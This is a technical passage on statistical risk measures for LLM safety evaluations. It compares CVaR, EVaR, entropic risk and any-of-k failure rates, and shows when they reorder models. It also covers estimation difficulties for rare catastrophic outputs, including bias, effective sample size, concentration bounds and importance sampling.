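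When a model fails on less than a 1 − α share of inputs, the worst 1 − α share contains all its failures and some harmless replies. CVaR at level α is the average harm over that share, so it equals mean harm divided by 1 − α. At level 0.95, CVaR is therefore 20 times mean harm for models that fail on under 5% of inputs, which gives 1 for model A and 0.4 for model B. It ranks such models exactly as mean harm does, with the same exchange rate of 10.

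In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this identity for rewards, where low values are bad, and find its effects in experiments. They study how to divide a limited number of queries among the steps of a language-model workflow to estimate its CVaR. On questions about financial reports, the divisions aimed at CVaR and at the mean typically coincided, and aiming at CVaR brought no gain. On MMLU-Pro, a general test with more frequent failures, the two divisions differed, and aiming at CVaR gave a clearly lower error in 23 of 24 settings where confident mistakes earned almost no credit.

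An evaluator can raise α until CVaR is no longer just a multiple of mean harm, but for well-behaved models α has to be very high. If a model misbehaves on 56 replies in 100,000, the rate OpenAI found for harassment in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, CVaR equals mean harm divided by 1 − α at every α up to 0.99944.

Once the failure rate exceeds 1 − α, the exchange rate can jump. If the quantile m at level α is between 0 and 1, a catastrophe counts as much as (10 − m)/(1 − m) minor failures, or 19 when m is 0.5. At m = 1 the rate is infinite. This happens for model B at level 0.99, where further minor failures have no effect but each further catastrophe replaces a minor failure in the tail. Above level 0.999 the tail contains only catastrophes, and CVaR stays at 10 even if they become more common. So for model B, CVaR either weights failures by their scores, as mean harm does, or ignores additional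 minor failures. No level gives catastrophes extra weight while still counting additional minor failures.

If an evaluation scores replies only as 0 or 1, CVaR gives no information beyond the failure rate, because it equals the failure rate divided by 1 − α, up to a ceiling of 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) shows that when classifiers are trained under this scoring, minimising CVaR selects the same ones as minimising the error rate, unless errors are so common that every available classifier has the same CVaR.

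*SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harms, uses CVaR at level 0.95 as its main safety measure. The identity matters less if most prompts produce some measurable risk, because the worst 5% are then a real tail. But the benchmark averages all scores at or above the quantile, the definition that gave the wrong CVaR for model B earlier. When most replies score zero, a small change in the failure rate can also make the result jump. For a model with minor failures on 5% of inputs, the quantile is 0 and the result is 0.05. If the failure rate rises to 5.1%, both become 1. The minimisation formula gives 1 at either failure rate.

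### The maximum and entropic value at risk

The maximum has an infinite exchange rate and does not depend on how often the catastrophe occurs. Model B has a maximum of 10 whether it causes a catastrophe on one input in a thousand or one in a billion.

EVaR, the worst mean harm under a cap on relative entropy, falls between CVaR and the maximum. It has the same exchange rate between minor failures and catastrophes as entropic risk at the θ that minimises the EVaR formula. This θ depends on the model, so the exchange rate can change even when the level is fixed. For model B at level 0.99, θ is about 0.80 and the exchange rate is about 2,400. If catastrophes become ten times rarer, θ rises to 0.95 and the exchange rate to about 8,600, while EVaR falls only from 7.49 to 5.75.

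Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, prefer EVaR to CVaR partly because CVaR does not depend on losses below the quantile. EVaR at level α falls when those losses shrink, provided that the probability of the top score is less than 1 − α. Model A does not meet this condition at level 0.99, because 5% of inputs have the top score, so its EVaR stays at 1 until the failure rate drops below 1%.

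Even when EVaR changes, the change may be too small to matter. Removing all of model B's minor failures lowers EVaR at level 0.99 from 7.49 to 7.48. It lowers CVaR from 1.9 to 1, because nine-tenths of those failures were in the worst 1% of inputs.

### Repeated tries

The any-of-k failure rate gives extra weight to rare failures, regardless of their severity. An input with elicitation probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about kp when kp is small and levels off at 1 when kp is large. With 10,000 tries, an input that elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples contributes 0.63, compared with 1 for an input that always elicits one. In a single-try failure rate, the rarely failing input would contribute only 0.0001.

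Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. On average, one output a day is harmful, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. In their repeated-sampling tests, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. For Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 16.6% to 99.5%, which leaves almost no room for the share to rise further if the model gets worse.

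The extra weight on rare failures can matter most for models that look safest. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates prompts that fail on the most likely answer from prompts that fail only when the evaluator samples several answers. For the stronger, more safety-tuned models it compared, most of the total risk came from the second group, whose failures would be missed by testing only the most likely answer.

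An evaluator can account for severity by recording the worst score in k tries instead of whether any try failed. Similarly, Chen and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt, keep those with an automatic score below a cutoff, and take the worst human rating among them. They then apply CVaR or another weighted average of quantiles across prompts. This counts a catastrophe as worse than a minor failure and still allows for an attacker who tries again.

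The table compares how the summaries respond to changes in a model's failures. The last column shows model B when its catastrophes fall from 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs. The any-of-k row uses 100 tries and assumes every input has the same elicitation probability.

| Summary | More severe catastrophes | More frequent catastrophes | Failures below the tail | Model B after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
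| Failure rate | No response | Rises in proportion | Count as much as catastrophes | 1.1% → 1.01% |
| Any-of-k failure rate | No response | Rises in proportion, then levels off at 100% | Count as much as catastrophes | 66.9% → 63.8% |
| Mean harm | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion | Count according to their scores | 0.02 → 0.011 |
| Entropic risk (θ = 1) | Rises exponentially while catastrophes are very rare, then one for one | Rises in proportion, then logarithmically | Count, but very little once catastrophes dominate | 3.14 → 1.17 |
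| CVaR (level 0.99) | Rises in proportion to the excess over the quantile | Rises linearly until catastrophes fill the tail, then stays flat | No effect | 1.9 → 1.09 |
| EVaR (level 0.99) | Rises in proportion if there are no other harms | Rises slowly, then stays flat at the maximum | Count very little, and not at all at the maximum | 7.49 → 5.75 |
| Maximum | Rises one for one | No response | No effect | 10 → 10 |

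## When a risk-weighted summary changes the ranking of models

Giving catastrophes extra weight changes models' scores but often doesn't change their ranking. For some pairs of models, no amount of risk aversion can change the order. Four results cover most of the cases an evaluator will meet.

### Scores with only two values

**Result 1.** Suppose every reply scores either 0 or h. Then any summary that depends only on the distribution of scores, and never falls when scores rise, ranks models by failure rate, though it may tie models whose failure rates differ.

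To prove it, let p be the lower failure rate and q the higher one. Let U be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and suppose one model fails when U is below p and the other when U is below q. Each model then has the right failure rate, and the model with rate q fails whenever the other does, so its score is never lower and its summary can't be lower either. The real models may fail on quite different inputs, but the summary depends only on the two score distributions.

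When every failure has the same harm h, entropic risk rises with the failure rate at every θ. A red-teaming study that records only whether each attack succeeded will therefore get the same leaderboard from entropic risk as from the attack success rate. CVaR and the maximum can produce ties; the maximum, for example, is h for every model that ever fails.

The mean plus variance violates the condition that the summary never falls when scores rise, and it can rank a model that always fails as safer than one that fails half the time. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns against combining the mean with the standard deviation, because the result can contradict the preferences of every risk-averse evaluator.

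The proof also covers longer scales. A harm score X is below Y in first-order stochastic dominance if X exceeds every threshold no more often than Y does. As Mu and colleagues note, this holds exactly when the two models' scores can be paired so that X is never above Y. X is then at least as safe as Y under every summary that meets the conditions of result 1.

Few pairs of models will pass such a strict test. Models A and B fail it because A exceeds a score of 0 more often than B (5% against 1.1%), but only B ever exceeds 1. Two distributions with the same mean can't be ordered this way unless they are identical, as *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) points out.

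### The increasing convex order

A weaker condition is enough for summaries that are averse to risk. X is below Y in the increasing convex order if

E[max(X − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)] for every threshold t.

Actuaries call this the stop-loss order, because the expectation is the fair premium for a contract that pays all losses beyond t. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) gives two equivalent conditions. The first is that E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every non-decreasing convex function φ, and the second is that, at every level, the CVaR of X is at most that of Y.

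If X is below Y in the increasing convex order, no OCE and no shortfall risk with a convex loss function ℓ ranks X as worse. If neither is below the other, their ranking by CVaR depends on the CVaR level.

The proof assumes a finite list of possible scores. On that list, any convex function that never decreases equals a constant plus a sum of terms c × max(x − t, 0), with c positive, because each term increases the slope from the score t onwards. Comparing X and Y at every threshold therefore gives E[φ(X − m)] ≤ E[φ(Y − m)] for every m. Adding m to both sides and minimising over m gives the result for OCEs. For shortfall risk, any allowance that is large enough for Y is also large enough for X, so the smallest allowance for X is no larger than the smallest for Y. The statement about CVaR follows from Guéant's equivalence, because if CVaR ranked the models the same way at every level, one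 model would be below the other.

The result extends beyond these two families. Föllmer and Weber report that every convex risk measure based only on the distribution respects this kind of dominance, and *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists the classes of measures for which others have proved it. Quantiles are an exception, according to *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020). Suppose one model scores 1 on 2% of inputs and another scores 10 on 0.5%. The model with the milder failures is lower in the increasing convex order, but its 0.99 quantile is higher (1 versus 0).

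Model B has the same mean harm, 0.02, as a model with minor failures on 2% of inputs and no catastrophes. Replacing half of those minor failures with gambles that each have a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and otherwise do no harm gives model B. Each gamble has a mean harm of 1, the same as the failure it replaces. Economists call this change a mean-preserving spread, and by Jensen's inequality it can't lower the expectation of a convex function, so no OCE can rank model B as safer. The failure rate ranks model B as safer, at 1.1% against 2%, because it ignores severity.

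An evaluator can often establish the order without checking every threshold. *Variance Contracts* (2020) cites Karlin and Novikoff's criterion. By this criterion, X is below Y in the increasing convex order if X's mean is no higher than Y's and there is a single point below which X exceeds each threshold at least as often as Y, and above which Y exceeds each threshold at least as often as X. This works because the gap E[max(Y − t, 0)] − E[max(X − t, 0)] is never negative. As t rises, the gap starts at the difference in means, which isn't negative, grows until the crossing, and then shrinks towards zero. So when two distributions cross only once, a risk-weighted summary can reverse the ranking by mean only if the model with the lower mean has the heavier tail.

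Models A and B are such a pair. The average excess harm over a threshold of 0 is 0.05 for model A and 0.02 for model B, but over a threshold of 1 it is zero for model A and 0.009 for model B. Neither model has the lower average at every threshold, so CVaR must rank them differently at different levels. Let s be the tail share, 1 − α. When s is between 1.1% and 5%, CVaR is 1 for model A and 0.02/s for model B. The two are equal at s = 2%, or α = 0.98, and model A looks worse below that level of α while model B looks worse above it.

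Because real score distributions often cross, Nitsure and colleagues also use a relaxed version of dominance. Applied to harm, it compares two models' total harm in the worst share s of inputs, for every s from 0 to 1. The method squares the gap between the two totals at each s, takes the area under the squared gap, and computes what fraction of that area comes from values of s at which a given model is worse. With only two models, the one with a fraction below one-half ranks as safer.

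For rare catastrophes, the relaxed test loses most of the protection that dominance was meant to provide. Model B is worse than model A only at tail shares below 2%, which contribute about 0.1% of the area, so the test strongly favours model B. The test may work well for toxicity scores, where bad outputs are common, but for catastrophes the evaluator would do better to report the tail share at which the curves cross.

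### Ties under entropic risk

Result 3 is that if one model has the lower mean harm and the other has the lower maximum, their entropic risks must be equal at some positive θ. On a scale with finitely many scores, the number of values of θ at which E[exp(θX)] is the same for both models, counting θ = 0, is at most the number of times the difference between their score frequencies changes sign as the score increases.

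Mu and colleagues show that entropic risk moves continuously from the mean to the maximum as θ goes from zero to infinity. The model with the lower mean has the lower entropic risk when θ is near zero and the higher one when θ is large, so the two models must tie at some θ in between.

To count the ties, let dⱼ be the share of model B's inputs that score xⱼ minus the share of model A's. The models tie when

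Σ dⱼ exp(θxⱼ) = 0.

One solution is always θ = 0, because each model's shares add up to 1. It is irrelevant to which model is safer, since entropic risk approaches the mean as θ approaches 0, and the models' means can differ.

Substituting t = exp(θ) turns the sum into a polynomial when the scores are whole numbers. By Descartes's rule of signs (1637), a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. Anari (2026), in *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials*, proves the rule for powers that needn't be whole numbers, and *Divide and Conquer* (2023) states it directly for sums of exponentials.

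The proof rests on Rolle's theorem, which says that between any two zeros of a smooth function its derivative has a zero. Pick a place where the coefficients change sign and a number x* between the two scores on either side of it. Multiplying the sum by exp(−θx*) leaves its zeros where they were. The derivative of the product is

exp(−θx*) × Σ dⱼ(xⱼ − x*) exp(θxⱼ).

The factor xⱼ − x* reverses the signs of only the coefficients with xⱼ < x*, which removes exactly one sign change. By Rolle's theorem, the original sum has at most one more zero than this derivative. Repeating the step eventually gives a sum with no sign changes, which has no zeros.

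For models A and B, the differences in frequency are +0.039 at a score of 0, −0.04 at 1 and +0.001 at 10. The signs change twice, so there is at most one tie apart from θ = 0. With t = exp(θ), and after multiplying by 1,000, the equation is

t¹⁰ − 40t + 39 = 0.

Dividing by t − 1 removes the root at θ = 0 and leaves 1 + t + t² + … + t⁹ = 40. The solution is t ≈ 1.287, or θ ≈ 0.252, where both models have an entropic risk of about 0.056. The left-hand side is the number of minor failures that count as much as one catastrophe, and the two models have equal risk when that number is 40.

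Gauss showed in 1828, according to *On generalizing Descartes' rule of signs to hypersurfaces* (2021), that the number of positive roots and the number of sign changes are either both even or both odd, provided that repeated roots count more than once. Any scale with three scores allows at most two sign changes and hence at most one reversal. With four scores there can be two:

| Score | Model E | Model F |
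|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| 1 | none | 6.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | none |
| 3 | none | 1% |

Model E has the lower mean (0.090 against 0.095) and the lower maximum, so it ranks as safer at both small and large θ. But the models tie at θ = 0.405 and θ = 0.693, and between those values model F ranks as slightly safer. An evaluator who reports entropic risk at the lowest and highest defensible θ bounds each model's value, but the ranking can still differ at intermediate θ. *Some remarks about Descartes' rule of signs* (2013) shows that coefficients with a given sequence of signs can produce as many roots as the rule allows, at any positive values, so longer scales can produce more reversals.

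The best evidence on how often repeated ties occur in practice comes from farming. *Preference Among Risky Prospects Under Constant Risk Aversion* (McCarl, 1988) compares the returns from different machinery, tillage methods and other farm choices in earlier studies. It uses a version of the sign-change bound, also due to Karlin, in which the number of ties at nonzero θ is at most the number of times the cumulative distributions cross. Of the 142 pairs in McCarl's table, 35 never crossed, 78 crossed once and 29 crossed more than once. The bound is only a maximum, and a pair can cross ten times without producing any tie. McCarl found pairs with several ties, but never more than one at a positive level of risk aversion. Crop returns are a poor stand-in for harm scores, most of which are zero, but his results suggest that repeated reversals are unusual.

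When the distributions cross only once, evaluators whose disutility function isn't exponential can also use the parameter value at which the two models tie. *Simplifying the Choice between Uncertain Prospects Where Preference is Nonlinear*, the Hammond paper on which McCarl builds, covers this case. Any disutility function ranks model B as worse if its Arrow–Pratt coefficient v″/v′ is above 0.252 at every score from 0 to 10, and model A as worse if the coefficient is below 0.252 throughout that range.

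The argument combines results 2 and 3. At θ = 0.252, exp(θX) has the same mean for both models and the two distributions cross once, so model B's distribution is a mean-preserving spread of model A's. Bäuerle and Rieder describe greater risk aversion as a further bending of the utility function. For harm, a disutility function more risk-averse than exp(θx) is an increasing convex function of exp(θx), so the spread can only raise expected disutility. If the disutility function is less risk-averse, it is a concave function of exp(θx), and the spread can only lower expected disutility.

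The rule doesn't settle the ranking when an evaluator squares the scores. The coefficient at a score of x is then 1/x, which is above 0.252 for scores up to about 4 and below it for higher ones, so the evaluator has to calculate the ranking directly.

### How the score scale moves the tie

Adding a constant to every score does not change the θ at which the models tie under entropic risk, but rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 100 changes it to 0.0252. McCarl observed both effects in his farm data. Under CVaR, the models still tie at α = 0.98 after either change.

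Changing the score of just one kind of failure moves both ties. Suppose minor harms keep a score of 1 and the judge gives catastrophes a different score:

| Score for a catastrophe | θ at the tie | CVaR level at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.985 |
| 9 | 0.301 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.252 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0 | every level up to 0.95 |

At θ = 0.28, raising the judge's score for a catastrophe from 9 to 10 changes model B's ranking from safer to worse. The CVaR level at which the models tie moves much less, although a small move can still change the ranking for an evaluator who has picked a level close to it. If a catastrophe scores 40 or more, model B is worse at every positive θ.

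Merging scores can remove a tie. If the judge can't tell a working recipe from a vague hint and scores both as 1, result 1 applies, and model B ranks as safer under every summary that meets that result's conditions. Rounding can also remove ties. In one of McCarl's datasets, with returns of around $250 an acre, rounding to the nearest dollar removed one tie and changed the largest remaining one by 400%.

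First-order dominance still holds after any relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order. The increasing convex order still holds if the relabelling is also convex, but can fail otherwise. For example, no OCE ranks the model with minor failures on 2% of inputs as worse than model B. But if a catastrophe scores 5 instead of 10, model B's mean harm falls to 0.015, which is lower than the other model's. Many judges only sort replies into low, medium and high severity. Until someone assigns numbers to those labels, first-order dominance is the only one of these comparisons that an evaluator can use.

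### Inputs, samples and repeated tries

So far X has been the score of one sampled output. Evaluators who sample many outputs per input can instead define X as the input's elicitation probability, or as the chance of at least one failure in k tries. The choice of X can reverse a ranking of models even when their average failure rates are identical.

Result 4 applies when the elicitation probabilities of model D are a mean-preserving spread of those of model C. Every OCE of the elicitation probabilities then ranks C as at least as safe as D, but every any-of-k failure rate ranks D as at least as safe as C.

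The statement about OCEs is result 2 applied to elicitation probabilities instead of harm scores. For the any-of-k failure rate, the second derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is

−k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2),

which is never positive. The function is therefore concave, and by Jensen's inequality a spread can't raise its average.

In an extreme example with 1,000 inputs, Model C has an elicitation probability of 0.001 on every input. Model D always fails on one input and never fails on the other 999.

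| Summary | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean elicitation probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Entropic risk of single outputs, scored 0 or 1, θ = 10 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Entropic risk of elicitation probabilities, θ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.314 |
| Any-of-k failure rate, k = 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

Single outputs take only two values and both models have the same failure rate, so by result 1 every summary of the single-output distribution gives a tie. Under entropic risk of the elicitation probabilities, model D looks over 300 times as bad as model C, because the exponential is convex and gives most of the weight to the one input that always fails. Under the any-of-k failure rate, model C looks over 600 times as bad as model D, because each extra try is another chance of failure on model C's inputs but adds nothing on an input that has already failed.

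Even the probability of at least one harmful output depends on how people use the model. Suppose they send 1,000 requests. If they send each of the 1,000 inputs once, the probability is 63% for model C and 100% for model D. Jones and colleagues call this probability aggregate risk. For a list of n inputs, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that input i produces a harmful output. If each request is an independent random draw from the 1,000 inputs, the probability is 63% for both models. If someone picks one input at random and sends it 1,000 times, the probability is 63% for model C and 0.1% for model D.

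Jones and colleagues also define the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the inputs, which is 0.001 for model C and 1 for model D. This risk matters most when users share prompts that work, since a single post could let anyone make model D fail. However, a developer who finds the bad input can block it, while model C has no particular input to block. A test that takes only the most likely reply to each input would detect model D's failure and give model C a perfect score.

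With unequal averages, the ranking can depend on the number of tries. Suppose one model has an elicitation probability of 0.5 on 4% of inputs and zero on the rest, while another has 0.01 on every input. The first model fails more often after one try (2% against 1%) and after three (3.5% against 3.0%), but less often after four (3.75% against 3.9%). The order can't change again after that, because (1 − p)^k equals exp(k ln(1 − p)) and so the sign-change bound applies with k in place of θ. The differences in frequency change sign twice here, so the two failure rates can be equal at no more than two values of k. One is k = 0, before either model has been tried, and the other is between 3 and 4.

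Evaluators can also add up harm over a whole deployment. Over a million independent inputs, the total harm is about 50,000 for model A and 20,000 for model B, with standard deviations of about 220 and 330. The CVaR of the total at level 0.99 is about 50,600 for model A and 20,900 for model B, which reverses the ranking for single inputs at the same level. If model B's catastrophes really are independent, there are enough of them at this scale to make their total predictable.

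Entropic risk is additive across independent inputs, so at a fixed θ it ranks the models the same way on total harm as on a single input. The work of Mu and colleagues implies that no number of independent inputs can make one model's total first-order dominate the other's, since that would require one model to have the lower entropic risk at every θ, which neither model does. At θ = 0.5, model B still ranks as worse over the million inputs, even though its total harm is almost certain to be less than half of model A's.

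## Estimating a tail from a limited number of inputs

The comparisons so far used the true score distributions of models A and B. A real evaluator has only a sample of scores, and the catastrophes that decide the ranking may be missing from it. The usual way to estimate entropic risk from the scores x₁, …, xₙ of n independent inputs is to replace the expectation with the sample average:

(1/θ) ln[(exp(θx₁) + … + exp(θxₙ))/n].

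### Bias

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimated entropic risk is too low on average whenever scores vary. Other OCEs have the same problem. For each fixed m, the sample average of m + φ(X − m) is unbiased, but the estimate is the minimum over m, and the expected minimum can't exceed the minimum of the expected values. Sample CVaR is therefore also too low on average, but sample mean harm is unbiased.

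Sadana and colleagues measured the bias in estimates of entropic risk, using simulated insurance claims from a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. The true entropic risk for this distribution has a simple formula, which gives 2.74 at θ = 1 and 3.27 at θ = 2. They drew 10,000 samples at each of four sizes, from 50 to 500 claims. The estimates fell further below the true values as θ rose. At high θ the gap was still large with 500 claims, so an insurer who set premiums from these estimates would charge too little.

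Their correction starts by fitting a distribution to the data and drawing many new samples of the same size from it. The entropic risk of the fitted distribution is known, so they can measure how far the estimate from each new sample falls short. They add the median shortfall to the original estimate. A standard maximum-likelihood fit made the correction too small, so they tried two fits that give the tail more weight. One matches how entropic risk varies across subsets of the data, and the other matches the largest loss in each subset.

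In a test with 10,000 simulated losses and θ = 3, the existing estimators gave values well below the truth for two of three projects. Matching entropic risks removed much of the bias, but matching the largest losses gave estimates that were too high. One existing estimator, which leaves out one loss at a time, was too high on average but fell below the truth in more than 75% of samples, because a few huge estimates raised its average. For an evaluator who will draw only one sample, the median error is often more informative than the mean.

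### A sample without a catastrophe

Angell and colleagues used a set of 313 harmful requests, so suppose an evaluator tests model B on 313 inputs drawn from P. The probability of seeing no catastrophe is 0.999³¹³, or 73%. The table gives the estimated entropic risk for each number of catastrophes, assuming that minor failures make up their expected 1% of the sample.

| Catastrophes in the sample | Probability | Estimate at θ = 0.5 | Estimate at θ = 1 |
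|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.78 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1.33 | 4.95 |
| Average over all samples | | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| True value | | 0.286 | 3.14 |

At θ = 0.5 the bias is only about 0.04, but no single sample gives an estimate near the true value. Most estimates are about 20 times too low, and nearly all the others are almost three times the true value or more. Model A's entropic risk is 0.064 and easy to estimate, so about three in four evaluators would rank model B as safer even though B is worse at this θ.

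A bias correction can't fix the estimate when the sample contains no scores from the tail. A first-order correction that Sadana and colleagues tested adds the variance of exp(θx), divided by nθ times the square of its mean. For a sample of model B with no catastrophes, this adds about 0.00003. Fitting a smooth distribution to 310 zeros and three ones doesn't help either, because those scores give no evidence that a 10 is possible.

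An evaluator who sees no catastrophes in n inputs can still put an upper limit on the catastrophe rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The exact limit is the upper end of the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval when no catastrophes are seen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, and notes that the lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, at which point both ends jump.

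After 313 inputs without a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the catastrophe rate. At that rate, entropic risk at θ = 0.5 would be about 1.8, so the evaluator knows only that entropic risk is between 0.013 and 1.8. That range includes models much safer than model A and models much worse than model B. CVaR at level 0.99 is no more certain, since it could be anywhere from about 1 to 9.6.

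Showing that a model's entropic risk is below 0.1 takes about 10,000 inputs without a catastrophe at θ = 0.5 and about 750,000 at θ = 1, if minor failures stay at 1%.

### Effective sample size

Each input contributes to the estimate in proportion to its weight w = exp(θx), so a few inputs can dominate. The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

is the number of equally weighted inputs that would be about as informative. It equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single input dominates. In a large sample it is about n divided by E[w²]/E[w]². *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) covers the link to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here the ratio is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the tilted distribution from P.

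For model B, the ratio is 17 at θ = 0.5, so 313 inputs are equivalent to about 18. At θ = 1, the ratio is 914, so 313 inputs are equivalent to less than one. For the gamma-distributed claims of Sadana and colleagues, the ratio is 2.9 at θ = 1 but about 200 million at θ = 2, which explains why 500 claims were far too few.

Applying the same formula to the observed scores can be badly misleading. At θ = 0.5, a sample of model B with no catastrophes has nearly equal weights, so its effective sample size is 312. A sample with one catastrophe has an effective sample size of 10, even though it contains far more information about the risk. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the sample is already known to include the worst kinds of failure.

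The standard error of estimated entropic risk is approximately

(1/θ) × √((E[w²]/E[w]² − 1)/n).

If scores range from 0 to M and a = exp(θM), the ratio E[w²]/E[w]² can be as large as (1 + a)²/(4a), or about a/4 when a is large. It reaches this maximum when the model's only failures have the top score and occur at a rate of about 1/a. In the worst case, the number of inputs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with θ times the score range. On a scale from 0 to 10, a standard error of 0.1 can take about 15,000 inputs at θ = 0.5 and 550,000 at θ = 1. Estimates can also be imprecise at low risk aversion. With 313 inputs, even the mean harm of model B has a standard error of 0.019, almost as large as the mean of 0.02.

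A well-known rule of thumb gives fewer inputs, which can be too few. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another takes roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the relative entropy of the first distribution with respect to the second. Estimating entropic risk amounts to reweighting samples from P to match the tilted distribution. For model B at θ = 1, the relative entropy is 6.4 nats, so the rule gives about 600 inputs. At θ = 0.5 it gives fewer than two, which can't be enough to learn about catastrophes that occur once in a thousand inputs.

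*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the discrepancy. Relative entropy averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones, whereas the chi-squared divergence uses their squares. The sample size suggested by relative entropy is never larger than the one suggested by the chi-squared divergence, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. Rare, large weights are what matter for catastrophes, so the ratio of 17 is a safer guide than the rule of thumb.

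### Concentration bounds

Formal guarantees limit how often an estimate can be far from the truth. For shortfall risk, *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves that if the loss function ℓ never has a slope above K and the scores have light enough tails, then

P(error > ε) ≤ 2c₁ exp(−c₂nε²/K²),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the scores' tails. Doubling the steepest slope therefore quadruples the number of inputs needed for the same guarantee. Ghosh, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024), in *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation*, give bounds for OCEs. They also bound the probability of picking the wrong option when a decision-maker samples several and wants the one with the best OCE, which is the problem of choosing the safest of several models. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026)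 extends such error bounds to functions whose slope has no limit, such as the exponential on an unbounded scale.

When scores run from 0 to M, a simple argument gives explicit constants for OCEs. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that the sample share of scores at or below x differs from the true share by more than d, for any x, is at most 2exp(−2nd²). A gap of d can change the OCE by at most KMd, where K is now the steepest slope of φ between −M and M, and so

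P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/(K²M²)).

For CVaR at level 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 10, K is 100, and the bound requires 1.8 million inputs for an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. For model B, the ordinary normal approximation gives an estimate of about 3,000. The bound requires far more because it holds for every possible score distribution. For entropic risk, K is exp(θM), so the required number of inputs grows with K², or exp(2θM).

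### Importance sampling

An evaluator who can't draw more ordinary samples can sample from a proposal distribution that produces harm more often, then correct for the change by weighting each output by p/q, where p is its probability under the model being tested and q is its probability under the proposal. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

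Suppose a proposal raises model B's catastrophes from 0.1% to 10% of draws without changing their relative frequencies. About 31 of 313 draws are then catastrophic, and each counts as one-hundredth of a catastrophe to correct for the higher rate. The standard error of the estimated catastrophe rate is 17% of the true value, compared with 179% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 35,000 inputs to match that precision.

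The ideal proposal for estimating E[exp(θX)] is the tilted distribution, because the weight p/q then cancels the factor exp(θX) and every draw gives the same estimate. If scores are only 0 or 1 and the aim is to estimate the failure rate, the ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to harmful outputs, which the tilted distribution approaches as θ grows. Sampling directly from either distribution requires already knowing which outputs are harmful, so practical methods approximate them.

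Angell and colleagues use deliberately less safe versions of the tested model as proposals. For a fixed request, they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so the comparison can't confirm their estimates far below 1 in 10,000, some of which are below one in a billion.

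Each of these estimates applies to one wording of one request. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none designed to trick the tested model, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Measuring each input accurately doesn't replace testing many inputs, so the researchers also used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest probabilities among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close.

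The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that reliably recognises harm. It also depends on the proposal causing the same kinds of harm as the tested model. If the proposal almost never produces some harmful output, a sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports an extreme form of this failure in small transformers. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero.

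### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast a model's behaviour on many more queries than an evaluator can test. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. They then extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

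The straight line means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst query's elicitation probability will be 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000, and 6.5% among a million, all far higher than any observed in the evaluation.

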